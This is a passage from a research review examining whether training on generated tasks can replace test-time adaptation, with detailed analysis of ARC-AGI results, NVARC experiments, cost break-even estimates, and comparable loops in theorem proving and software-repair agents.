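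A robotics experiment shows that variety in training helps more when it matches what will be new at test time. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) compared training on eight scenes with the same object to training on eight objects in one scene each. Varying the scenes worked better on unseen scenes by 6.6 percentage points, and varying the objects worked better on unseen objects by 9.4 points.

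### More tasks or more kinds of task

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) examined how many training tasks a system needs, using CoinRun, a simple video game whose levels are generated by a program. Agents trained on between 100 and 16,000 levels, then played new levels of the same game without further training. With fewer than 4,000 training levels, they did much better on those levels than on new ones, and the difference was still noticeable at 16,000. The best agents trained on a new level in each episode, about two million in all.

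Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found that a model's behaviour changed once it had trained on enough different tasks. Each task had a hidden linear formula with eight coefficients. The model saw up to 16 noisy examples and predicted the next value, with no change to its weights. When it had trained on few formulas, it predicted as if no others existed, and training on more examples of the same formulas strengthened this tendency. Above a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 formulas, training on more examples instead brought it closer to the best general method, which works for any formula.

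This result supports the Foundation's argument, because a finite number of tasks covered an infinite task space once the model had learned a general procedure. But the threshold can't be applied to ARC, since it rose with the number of coefficients, and ARC rules differ from one another in far more ways than lists of eight numbers do.

Both experiments drew their training and test tasks from the same source. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) instead tested models on new kinds of task. They built 400 environments by hand, each of which generates unlimited problems of one type, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku. They trained versions of each of four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments and tested them on 50 others. All four models did better with more environments. Since even one environment generates unlimited problems, a shortage of problems cannot explain why the models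 trained on just one did worse.

Other fields show a similar pattern. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) found that the variety of concepts and combinations mattered more for image models than the amount of data. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) found that language models handled new sentence structures better when their training data included more ways of building phrases.

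Training does not always need to cover every possible task. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) trained a robot on a quarter of 64 possible tasks, chosen to include all the important pairs of instructions. The robot succeeded on 78.2% of attempts at the remaining tasks, compared with 78.6% overall for a robot trained on all 64.

New environments may also help less as they begin to overlap. *EnvFactory* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, reports a larger gain from increasing the number of environments from 50 to 75 than from 75 to 85. But the second step added only ten environments, so we would expect a smaller gain even without overlap. In *CUA-Gym* (2026), spreading the same total of 3,000 demonstrations across 80 simulated computer environments instead of 10 improved results only modestly.

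### Moving the work into training

Test-time adaptation takes extra compute on every task, whereas training is done once. If a model finds the right rule in 2% of its attempts, it needs 50 attempts on average to find it. If training raises the solve rate to 60%, it needs fewer than two. Training moves the search earlier, to when the model attempts generated tasks and the verifier selects the successful traces.

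Whether this saves money depends on how many tasks the model will face. If $F$ is the cost of generating the tasks and training on them, $a$ the cost of solving a task with adaptation and $b$ the cost without it, the developer breaks even after

$$n = \frac{F}{a - b}$$

tasks, provided that accuracy stays the same. As an illustration, let $F$ be \$150,000 and $b$ be \$0.10. For comparison, Zeng and colleagues report that DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems, cost roughly \$138,000 to build.

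| Cost per task with adaptation | Saving per task | Tasks needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| \$0.60 | \$0.50 | 300,000 |
| \$2.60 | \$2.50 | 60,000 |
| \$200 | \$199.90 | about 750 |

The last row uses the estimated cost of the cheaper o3 preview run on ARC-AGI-1. Even at that cost, the savings on a hidden set of 120 tasks would not cover the cost of training. A developer would therefore need another reason to run the loop for ARC, such as a higher score, skills that are useful elsewhere, or a contest that limits computing during the test but not beforehand.

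Training can also be much cheaper. One of Zeng and colleagues' main training runs took about 1,100 GPU hours. At an assumed \$2 per GPU hour, the run would cost \$2,200, so saving \$0.50 per task would recover that cost after 4,400 tasks. This estimate leaves out the considerable human work of building the environments.

Partial coverage saves less. If the model first tries each task without adaptation, succeeds on 80% of them, and adapts on the rest, the average saving in the middle row falls from \$2.50 to \$1.98 and the break-even point rises to about 76,000 tasks. The system also has to detect when its first answer is wrong, which is not always possible from an ARC task's demonstrations.

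### How to tell whether coverage has replaced adaptation

Researchers could separate the effects of coverage and adaptation by testing a model on familiar and new families of rules, with adaptation on and off for each. With adaptation off, the model's weights would stay fixed, and it could not search and could reason only briefly. The invented scores below show three possible results.

| Explanation | Familiar rules, off | Familiar rules, on | New rules, off | New rules, on |
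|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage has replaced adaptation | 85% | 87% | 10% | 25% |
| The model relies on adaptation | 20% | 85% | 15% | 80% |
| The model generalises broadly | 85% | 87% | 80% | 84% |

If a model with adaptation turned off scored high on familiar rules but much lower on new ones, that would be evidence that dense coverage had replaced adaptation. If its accuracy did not fall sharply on new rules, the model might instead have learned to infer rules quickly, which would be more impressive than dense coverage of one benchmark.

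The new rules must be about as hard for people as the familiar ones. Otherwise, a drop in score could just reflect their difficulty. They must also do something different from the familiar rules, since Pruthi and colleagues showed how much hidden equivalents can inflate a score. Holding out whole families of rules is safer than picking test tasks at random, because a random choice leaves tasks closely related to the test tasks in the training set.

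Reasoning is the hardest form of adaptation to switch off. Models often need to write out intermediate steps to apply a new combination of operations, even when they aren't searching for the rule. Banning written reasoning would therefore make coverage look worse than it is, but unlimited reasoning would let the model adapt. Researchers could instead lower the token limit gradually. If accuracy held up until the model barely had room to state and apply the rule, that would support the Foundation's stronger claim, that training can remove the need for adaptation outright. If the model needed much less reasoning than before but still had to test several hypotheses, only the weaker claim would hold.

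Some experiments have tested models on new kinds of problem after reinforcement learning. In *OMEGA* (2025), a model improved at familiar types of mathematics problem, but its accuracy stayed near zero on most of those that required a new strategy. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained models to write programs that simulate motion. The trained models could combine skills learned separately and solve some harder variants, but their accuracy remained near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion. Dense coverage without broad generalisation would produce these results. But neither result shows that the models had stopped adapting on the familiar problems, and the new ones may simply have been too hard for them.

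## What generated tasks have done on ARC

Entrants in the ARC competitions have trained on generated tasks for several years, so their results offer some evidence on whether such training can replace adaptation. Their scores come from different sets of tasks and need to be distinguished. During the contest, Kaggle, the website that runs it, shows a "public leaderboard" of scores on the semi-private tasks, according to Chollet and colleagues. Scores on the private tasks decide the prizes. Each set has 120 ARC-AGI-2 tasks, so one task is worth about 0.8 percentage points.

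### Writing programs and answering directly

Li and colleagues used their BARC tasks to train two kinds of model, one that writes a Python program to carry out the rule and one that writes the output grid directly. The two solved different ARC-AGI-1 tasks, although they shared an architecture and were trained on the same problems. Writing programs worked better on tasks that required exact calculation or combined several concepts, while writing the grid directly worked better on tasks that depended on a looser visual impression. Which tasks a model solves therefore depends on the form of its answers as well as on its training tasks.

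Another advantage of programs is that a solver can test them on the demonstrations. Nguyen and Trinh measured this benefit with a reasoning model on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2. A single attempt per input scored 38.47. They then had the model write a program after its answer, and used the program's output as a second answer if the program reproduced every demonstration. This raised the score to 48.47. A complete second attempt scored slightly higher, at 49.86, but was much longer than the program, with up to 64,000 more tokens of reasoning.

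### NVARC, the winner of 2025

The winning entry of ARC Prize 2025 relied heavily on generated tasks. Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget of NVIDIA, who competed as NVARC, scored 24.03% on the private set at \$0.20 per task. The runner-up scored 16.53%. NVIDIA describes the 24.03% as a public-leaderboard score, but the ARC Prize Foundation's results list it as a private one.

Entries had to run offline on four modest GPUs and finish all 240 hidden tasks within twelve hours. Long reasoning would not fit within that limit, so the team used it beforehand to prepare the training data. Language models wrote new puzzles and their code in stages, and the team then trained a model with four billion parameters on the results. According to NVIDIA, this small model only had to recognise patterns and adapt them. This is similar to the Foundation's argument that training can do work a model would otherwise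 have to do during the test.

The training set had 104,539 puzzles, about 90% of them synthetic, far fewer than the "millions of tasks" in that argument. Each puzzle appeared about 31 times on average in altered form, which made 3.26 million samples. Other entrants generated more tasks. Despite its title, *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a contestant's system, with about 200 million parameters and more than 2.3 million synthetic tasks. Its task generators used symmetry, paths through the grid and cellular automata, in which each cell changes according to its neighbours.

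NVARC also kept test-time training, following the design of a leading team from 2024. Nguyen and Trinh describe what the released version does with each hidden task:

1. It adds a fresh set of trainable weights to the model and trains them on 128 altered copies of the task's demonstrations. The copies differ in orientation, colours and the order of the pairs.
2. It presents each test input in 16 rotated, reflected or recoloured versions.
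3. For each version, it searches for possible output grids and drops any partial grid whose probability falls below 20%.
4. It converts the candidates back to the original orientation and colours. It then ranks them by how many versions produced them and by the probability that the model assigns to them in eight further versions.
5. It submits the two best candidates.

All this takes between 9 and 23 minutes per task on one GPU.

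#### NVARC without adaptation

Nguyen and Trinh ran the released model four times on the semi-private set, and it scored 28.96 on average. In a single run without test-time training or search, with a second model choosing between some of its answers, it scored 10.42. Even after 3.26 million training samples, nearly two thirds of the score depended on test-time training and search.

That run doesn't separate the effect of test-time training from that of search. A smaller experiment left out the search, but it used very few tasks. On 18 inputs from the public evaluation set, the model solved two without test-time training and three with it. On 30 of Nguyen and Trinh's own synthetic tasks, whose rules came from a generator that NVARC had not used, it solved two without and six with. One extra input out of 18 is too small a difference to show that test-time training helped. The gain on the synthetic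 tasks is a little stronger as evidence, and it is what one would expect if test-time training matters most for tasks that the training data covers poorly.

Akyürek and colleagues had earlier found a large effect on ARC-AGI-1. Their method creates several small practice tasks from each task by hiding the output of one demonstration at a time, then updates the model's weights on altered copies of these practice tasks. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 53% on the public evaluation set. Accuracy was up to six times that of fine-tuned models whose weights were not updated during the test.

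These experiments measure how much adaptation helps models that had already trained on ARC-like data. The NVARC model had seen the synthetic data in every run, so the experiments don't measure how much that data helped.

### Adding real tasks or more synthetic ones

Nguyen and Trinh came closer to measuring that by continuing to train the released NVARC model on different data. The best results came from using only real tasks: 800 from ARC-AGI-1, the 1,000 training tasks of ARC-AGI-2 and its 120 public evaluation tasks. Many tasks appear in both benchmarks, so the 1,920 records contain only 1,147 different tasks. The model trained on 16 altered versions of each record for ten hours on one GPU. Its average semi-private score rose from 28.96 to 31.72, a gain of about three tasks.

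They then tried several mixtures with synthetic tasks from three sources: their corpus of 12,000 rules from a typed language, an older catalogue of 591 mechanisms written directly in Python, and a generator with only 72 short programs. The generator was designed to cover every input grid size from 1×1 to 30×30.

| Further training of the NVARC model | Runs | Average semi-private score |
|---|---|---|
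| None | 4 | 28.96 |
| 1,920 real tasks | 22 | 31.72 |
| The same, then a mixture with 25% from the older catalogue | 1 | 29.31 |
| A mixture with 86% from the older catalogue | 1 | 28.47 |
| 1,920 real tasks and 95,993 from the rule corpus | 1 | 28.61 |
| 1,920 real tasks and 5,580 synthetic ones | 1 | 28.06 |
| 1,090 real tasks and 36,000 that cover every grid size, after a smaller mixed set | 2 | 26.88 |

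No model trained with synthetic tasks did better than the one trained on real tasks alone. Using both kinds of model together didn't help either. Five runs averaged 30.53 when some GPUs used the real-task model and the others used a model trained on the real tasks and the whole rule corpus. The best NVARC configuration used the real-task model on all four GPUs with a more efficient schedule. It averaged 33.06 over five runs, with a best score of 34.86.

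The most informative failure came from training on the 36,000 tasks from the 72 programs. After two days of training, the model solved 148 of 240 new tasks from the same programs, up from 14. But it showed no measurable improvement on 30 real ARC evaluation tasks, where it solved eight of the 47 test inputs, down from nine.

#### Why the synthetic tasks did not help

Part of the pattern could be noise. When Nguyen and Trinh repeated identical NVARC runs, the scores had a standard deviation of 1.94 points, so a single score of 29.31 is not clearly worse than the real-task model's average of 31.72. But all six runs of synthetic-trained models scored below that average. If these models were really as good as the real-task model, each run would have about an even chance of scoring above it, and all six would fall below it only about once in 64 times. The six runs average 28.0, which is within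 the noise of the original model's 28.96. So there is fairly good evidence that the synthetic mixtures lost the benefit of training on real tasks, but little that they made the model worse than the original.

The NVARC model had already trained on millions of synthetic samples before Nguyen and Trinh added theirs. Another 96,000 tasks may add little to such a model even if the first 100,000 puzzles were essential, so we can't infer from the experiment how NVARC would have done without synthetic data.

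The synthetic tasks in the rule corpus also differ from real ones. Their outputs are rarely the same size as their inputs, although outputs in real tasks usually are. Output size is constant across all pairs in only 0.2% of the synthetic tasks, compared with 20% of the public evaluation tasks. The real training data included the 120 public evaluation tasks, which the Foundation had matched to the hidden sets for difficulty. If closeness to the benchmark is what matters, a few hundred real tasks could easily be more useful than tens of thousands of unusual ones.

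The mixtures also gave the model less practice on the real tasks. In the largest mixture, synthetic tasks outnumbered real ones by fifty to one, and the model saw each real task in two versions instead of 16. Some of the difference could come from this reduced practice rather than from anything harmful in the synthetic tasks. A cleaner experiment would hold the practice on real tasks constant and start from a model that had seen no synthetic tasks.

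Of these explanations, the mismatch has the most direct support, because the model trained on the 72 programs learned its synthetic tasks without transferring the skill. Such a mismatch is a problem for a developer with a poor generator, but it doesn't refute the Foundation's argument, which assumes that the generated tasks sample the benchmark's own task space.

### A reasoning model trained on its own traces

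Nguyen and Trinh also ran the loop's later steps once with Qwen3.8-27B, an open 27-billion-parameter model that reasons for tens of thousands of tokens before it answers. They had it attempt public ARC tasks, with no synthetic ones, and then trained it for about seven hours on 1,036 of the traces that led to correct answers.

The semi-private score eventually rose from 26.81 to 44.03. It would be easy to credit the training, but the sequence of runs suggests otherwise.

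| Model | How it used the twelve hours | Semi-private score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Two attempts of up to 64,000 tokens | 26.81 |
| Original | Two attempts of up to 88,000 tokens | 18.89 |
| Trained on its own traces | First run | 28.19 |
| Trained on its own traces | Two attempts of up to 32,000 tokens, with programs | 37.22 |
| Trained on its own traces | Attempts of up to 56,000 and 32,000 tokens, with programs | 44.03 |

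The trained model's first run scored only 1.4 points higher than the original model's. Most of the later gain came from better use of the time limit. When the original model made two very long attempts at each input, it left many inputs unanswered. The final procedure started a long first attempt at every input before it began any second attempts, and it asked for a Python program after each answer. Changes to the serving software also let an attempt continue past its token limit without being sent back to the model as a new request. In a test with shorter attempts, this raised the number of attempts completed per hour by 38%.

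The ARC Prize Foundation had already measured a score of 42.36 for the original model without the twelve-hour limit. The trained model therefore roughly matched what the original could score with more time.

Matched tests on the public evaluation set also showed no clear gain from training. With one attempt of up to 64,000 tokens per input, the trained model solved 63 of 172 inputs and the original solved 57, but the original solved 59 and 64 in two other runs at a different sampling setting. Each model solved 46 of the 90 inputs for which the training set included correct traces. Both models' reasoning averaged between 51,000 and 52,000 tokens.

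So the training made the model neither more accurate nor quicker, even on tasks it had practised. The result shows that a score can rise a lot after this kind of training for reasons that have almost nothing to do with it. The model had produced all thousand traces itself, and a thousand is very few by the standards of the Foundation's argument, so the result doesn't show what a million would do.

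Larger training sets did no better. A model trained on 1,824 traces, a quarter of them from other models, scored 29.03 on the semi-private set with the same code that had produced 44.03. Nguyen and Trinh did not test why, but they suggest that the other models' style of reasoning may have interfered, and that the model now tended to reason for longer and reach the token limit before finishing.

Another training set contained 1,284 ready-made explanations of rules, 1,000 of them for synthetic tasks, placed where the model would normally write its reasoning. The model trained on them solved nine of the 172 inputs with a limit of 32,000 tokens, compared with 37 for the model trained on its own traces. In 149 attempts its output began with "Solution summary.", and none of these attempts was correct. The explanations came from someone or something that already knew the rule, so they left out the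 search for it, and they seem to have taught the model to state a rule without searching for one. The two training sets also differed in other ways, including the number of traces, but the gap in results is very large.

### Scores with adaptation turned down

Models still score far lower on ARC when they answer immediately, which suggests that training has not made adaptation unnecessary. Nguyen and Trinh cite the Foundation's figures for the original Qwen3.8-27B on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2: with the same weights, it scored 1.5% with reasoning switched off, 22.8% at low effort and 42.4% at the highest effort.

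Nguyen and Trinh tried to close this gap by training the model to write the answer grid without any reasoning. They used 37,201 examples, 36,000 of them synthetic, and the trained model scored 2.08%. The low score may reflect weak training rather than a failure of coverage to replace adaptation. Even after they continued training on all 1,147 real tasks with known answers, the model solved none of nine inputs from five tasks in its own training data. Because the model hadn't learned its training tasks, the result is little evidence about whether learning them would have been enough.

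The ARC Prize Foundation reports in *ARC-AGI-3* that the newest base models, which answer without test-time adaptation, still performed poorly on ARC-AGI-1 as of March 2026. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (Moghe and Chin, 2026) gives an idea of how poorly. Moghe and Chin used DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, with its built-in reasoning switched off and no additional training on ARC. They put increasingly elaborate software around it and tested each version on the 400 public evaluation tasks.

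| How DeepSeek V3.2 approached each task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Answer at once | 15.5% |
| Reason step by step in a set format | 30.0% |
| Five agents look for patterns, then others write programs and test them on the demonstrations | 57.5% |
| The same, but a failing program can trigger a new search for patterns | 67.25% |

The last version cost \$0.62 per task. Moghe and Chin acknowledge that public tasks may have leaked into the model's original training data, which would inflate all four scores. Even so, the lowest score was only about one in six tasks correct at first sight, although the tasks had been public for years. The third version was limited mainly by whether the agents found the right rule. Choosing programs by their results on the demonstrations already captured about 95% of what was achievable with the programs the agents had written, so a better way of choosing would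 have gained little.

At least for the models tested, these comparisons contradict the strong form of the claim, that training can remove the need for adaptation entirely. They provide less evidence about the weak form, because a model also needs reasoning to apply a rule it already recognises.

The correct traces that Nguyen and Trinh kept from Qwen3.8-27B had a median length of about 38,000 tokens for evaluation tasks and about 12,000 for the whole set, which came mostly from training tasks. The model had at least one correct trace of 16,000 tokens or fewer for 619 of 935 training inputs, but for only four of 113 evaluation inputs. Even the largest grid has 900 cells, so a model that only had to state and apply a familiar rule would rarely need 38,000 tokens. The model was evidently still searching on the harder tasks. Partial coverage could explain the shorter traces on training tasks,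 but those tasks are also easier, and nobody has separated the two causes.

### What a task costs

Data on the cost of solving a task go back further than data on reasoning length. The table combines figures from Chollet and colleagues, ARC Prize, Nguyen and Trinh, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey by Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) with data up to February 2026.

| Benchmark | System | Score | Cost per task |
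|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | \$11.64 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0% | \$1.88 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | above 96% | \$7.17 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | \$0.81 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Pro with refinement software by the company Poetiq | 54% | \$31 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | \$2.20 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | \$13.62 |
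| ARC-AGI-2 | Qwen3.8-27B | 42.4% | \$0.45 |

Vahdati and colleagues calculate that the cost of a high score on ARC-AGI-1 fell 390-fold in a year, from \$4,500 per task for the preview of o3 to about \$12 for GPT-5.2 Pro. Estimates of o3's cost vary, however, and the fall is about 17-fold when measured from the cheaper o3 run, at about \$200 per task. GPT-5.2 Pro solved more tasks than o3 in either comparison.

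The Foundation's argument predicts a fall in cost, but other things also lower costs. Vahdati and colleagues attribute most of the fall to systems making fewer attempts in parallel. Systems need fewer attempts if each one is more likely to succeed, which could come from practice on ARC-like tasks or from better general reasoning. Companies also change their prices, and the price per token differs between models.

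Adaptation still improves scores. Poetiq's software had Gemini 3 Pro revise its answers repeatedly, without changing its weights, which added 23 points and made each task 38 times as expensive. Gemini 3 Deep Think cost nearly twice as much per task on ARC-AGI-2 as on ARC-AGI-1, although the format is identical. Chollet and colleagues argue that refinement like Poetiq's still requires a model with enough knowledge of the domain, so in their view coverage and adaptation work together.

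### The 2026 results

In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues judged that contestants mainly needed better engineering to reach the 85% required for the competition's Grand Prize. That judgment proved right. Faisal reports that by the end of the year, four teams had passed 85% on the private set of ARC-AGI-2. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, and Tufa Labs came second. Entries still had to run offline, so none of the winners could use a commercial model during the test.

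EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms the score and the prize. The score is strong evidence that an offline system can solve ARC-AGI-2. But neither news report explains how Chen's system was trained or whether it used generated tasks, so the score isn't evidence for or against the loop.

Frieder (2026), one of the top-ranked contestants, describes a system in more detail in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* and reports a semi-private score of 87.22 on the public leaderboard. Independent agents write programs for each task and test them in separate workspaces. Another agent, the refiner, then inspects the solutions and revises the candidate answers. The system adapts a great deal to each task, although the model's weights don't change in response to it.

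The agents all run on the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Nguyen and Trinh used the same model under the same limits, four L4 GPUs and twelve hours, and scored 56.67 on the semi-private set without fine-tuning it. They removed the least useful parts of the network to save memory and gave the model a tool for checking its programs. Their score was far higher than any they got with the two models they did fine-tune.

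Better adaptation can't explain all 30 points between the two systems. Frieder also compressed the model, retrained it to recover the lost accuracy, and recorded the agents' work so that the model could learn from it. One of the selected ARC-AGI-2 submissions used weights from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning resembles the loop's training step, but learning from the agents' recorded work does not require generated tasks. Frieder concludes that the score came from many complementary choices in design, inference and training, rather than from any single component.

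The best-documented results of 2026 come from systems that search extensively during the test. Contestants had a strict time limit, so they would have had good reason to drop the search if dense coverage by generated training tasks had made it unnecessary.

### Small models with little training data

Another group of systems is at the opposite extreme, with almost no coverage and nearly all the learning done on the test tasks. Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters that starts each task from random weights and trains on no other tasks. It adjusts its weights for about 20 minutes to find the shortest description of the task, and the answer follows from that description. It solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Both scores are low, but they cannot be the result of practice on other tasks.

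The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has seven million parameters and improves its answer in up to 16 steps. It scores 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. According to Moghe and Chin, Roye-Azar and colleagues found that about ten points of accuracy came from averaging across 1,000 altered versions of each task. The model also learns a separate label for each task, and without these labels its accuracy falls to zero. A single step gives about 94% of the final accuracy, so repeated refinement contributes little at test time.

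Mithil Vakde reached almost the same scores with an ordinary small transformer, described in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*. Vakde trained it from scratch on the training and evaluation puzzles together, without the answers to the test grids. The whole run took an hour and a half on one consumer GPU and cost 67 cents. The model solved 44% of the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 7% of ARC-AGI-2. Vakde says that every concept in the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set also occurs in the training set. If so, a few hundred real tasks cover the concepts, and the hard part is covering their combinations.

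The scores on ARC-AGI-2 fit this reading. Vahdati and colleagues found that systems of every type did two to three times worse on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. For TRM and Vakde's model the drop is about sixfold, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 fell only from 93.0% to 68.8%. A lack of prior training seems to hurt more on tasks with interacting rules than on tasks with simple ones. Large models also differ from these small ones in size, general knowledge and ability to reason at length, so ARC-like training data can't explain the whole difference.

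*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents AlexNot, a solver that has no neural network and doesn't learn from data. It searches for the shortest program that explains a task's demonstrations, guided by built-in detectors for the patterns that core knowledge covers. It scored 13.33% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, using 30 seconds of CPU time per task. Combined with NVARC, it reached 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. That is 2.6 points above the released NVARC model's average in Nguyen and Trinh's runs, which is not much more than the usual variation between runs.

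The highest score for a small model came in the 2026 competition, where a network with 76 million parameters scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, according to Faisal. That is higher than any of Nguyen and Trinh's runs with the NVARC model, which is about fifty times larger. The small network was trained from scratch, meaning it did not start from an existing model. Faisal does not say what data it trained on, so it could have been a few hundred puzzles, as with Vakde's network, or millions of generated ones.

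## The same loop in mathematics, software and computer use

Outside ARC, a task can be a theorem to prove, a bug to fix in a large program or a set of changes to make to a spreadsheet. Several groups have run all or large parts of the loop on such tasks, and their results on benchmarks written by others give some idea of how far the training carries over to unseen tasks.

### Mathematics

*Solving Olympiad Geometry Without Human Demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, an early success with generated tasks. A program drew random figures, deduced what followed from them, and traced each conclusion back to the parts of the figure that its proof used. Some of those parts, such as an extra midpoint, do not appear in the theorem, and finding them is often the hard step in an olympiad problem. A language model trained on 100 million of these theorems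 and proofs suggested such additions, and the deduction program did the rest of each proof. Together, the model and the program solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, compared with ten for the best earlier system.

AlphaGeometry's training theorems were generated together with their proofs, much as a program supplies the answer to a generated ARC task, so the model never had to solve its own training tasks. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had to find proofs itself. According to *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), AlphaProof trained on millions of problems that a model had translated from ordinary language into Lean, and it learned from the proofs that Lean accepted. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry.

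For the hardest problems, AlphaProof ran a version of the loop during the test. Bailey and colleagues note that a fixed Gemini model wrote variants of each problem, and the prover trained on them. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) lists Kimina-Prover as another system that can do this. These systems use generated tasks to adapt during the test, whereas the ARC Prize Foundation expects generated tasks to make such adaptation unnecessary.

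*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes earlier provers that trained in rounds on their own proofs of generated problems. The 200-round experiment by Bailey and colleagues is the best-documented long run of this kind. Its 3,323 target statements were automatic translations of problems from school to undergraduate level, and GPT-5 mini had removed those that a bad translation had made unprovable. Each round used at most one stepping stone per target, so the run used fewer than 665,000 generated tasks in total. The 7-billion-parameter Solver overtook the 671-billion-parameter model after 6.3 million proof attempts.

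The stepping stones seem to have helped for the intended reason. As the Solver got closer to proving a target, more of that target's stepping stones were suitable for training. But all of these results concern the targets themselves, so the olympiad scores are better evidence of transfer to new problems.

In theory, such a loop could keep expanding. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, treat theorems as points in a network and the conjecturer as a walker that moves between neighbouring points. They show that if the network is well connected, even a random walk lets the set of proved theorems grow exponentially. However, *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP, an earlier self-play prover, tended to concentrate on particular topics even when it started from varied statements. Chen and Li propose that the conjecturer choose new theorems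 that make the training set more diverse.

### Software

*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) made programming tasks by breaking working software. It took a repository, which holds a project's code and tests, and changed the code so that at least one passing test failed. A language model then wrote a bug report, and the solver had to make the tests pass again. The project's tests serve as the verifier, and the original code guarantees that a solution exists. This produced 50,137 tasks from 128 Python repositories for \$1,360 and about 20 hours of one person's work.

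To compare four ways of planting bugs, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 507 successful traces from each. The last column gives the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues.

| Source of the bug | Candidates that broke a test | Cost per candidate | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model inserts a bug on request | 56.0% | 0.38¢ | 5.7% |
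| A language model rewrites a function from its description | 35.0% | 3.93¢ | 8.8% |
| A simple program alters the code at random | 40.2% | Almost nothing | 8.6% |
| A language model undoes a real past change | 33.8% | 5.53¢ | 9.2% |

The last three scores are too close to rank, so random alterations, which cost almost nothing, worked about as well as the most expensive method. Bugs that a model inserted on request worked worst.

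For the main experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 17,906 attempts at 8,686 of the tasks and succeeded in 36% of them. Yang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,016 of the successful traces, and its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 6.8% to 40.2%. They had excluded the benchmark's 12 repositories from task generation, so the skill carried over to unfamiliar projects. However, the Qwen model learned much of that skill from a stronger model, so it wasn't improving itself. The attempts may also have cost far more than creating the tasks, up to about \$36,000 at the limit of \$2 each.

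*Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) compares SWE-smith with SWE-Gym, a collection of about 2,400 real issues. Training on SWE-smith gave slightly worse results, even though SWE-smith has far more tasks, and the paper concludes that real data is inherently more effective than synthetic data. One comparison can't establish that, because the two collections also differ in their repositories and kinds of bug.

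By contrast, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, had a single 32-billion-parameter model both plant and repair bugs, without a stronger model to learn from. Given a repository with no bug reports and no instructions for running the tests, the model works out how to run them, plants a bug, and removes or weakens the tests that would reveal it. Automatic checks confirm, among other things, that every changed file contributes to the bug. When repairing, the model sees the missing test code and has to make the full tests pass. Its failed repairs become new bugs for it to fix.

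This training added 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of 731 problems. The model consistently scored higher than a copy trained on human-written issues and tests for the same repositories. Both benchmarks describe their problems in ordinary language, which the self-play tasks never did, so the gains extended beyond the format used in training.

When simply told to insert bugs, the model tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as turning a 0 into a 1. It learned more when told to delete substantial pieces of code or undo past changes. Rewarding it for bugs of suitable difficulty made almost no difference. Yang and colleagues likewise found no clear trend when they trained on easier or harder tasks. In software, the kind of bug seems to matter more than its exact difficulty, as long as the model can sometimes fix it.

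Generated tasks are often too hard or too easy for a model to learn from through reinforcement learning. In a trial in *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a student model made four attempts at each of 63 planted bugs. It failed every time on 47 and succeeded every time on three, so 79% of the bugs gave reinforcement learning no difference in outcomes to learn from. A stronger teacher model fixed 17 of the 47 at least once.

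SWE-growth therefore trains the student on the teacher's repairs of bugs that the student never fixes, then uses reinforcement learning on bugs that it sometimes fixes. Starting from 101 issues, this method raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Pro from 27.7% to 31.7%. The researchers' own version of self-play without a teacher reached only 29.1%. That gain of 1.4 points is far below the 7.8 that Wei, Sun and colleagues reported, but they started from a different model, which had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

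### Puzzle suites with adjustable difficulty

A program that generates problems can also control their difficulty. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley et al., 2025) collects more than 100 generators for problems in areas such as algebra, logic and graph theory. Each generator has its own verifier and settings that make the problems easier or harder, such as the length of a list or the size of a grid. The supply of problems is practically unlimited, and checking an answer takes almost no compute.

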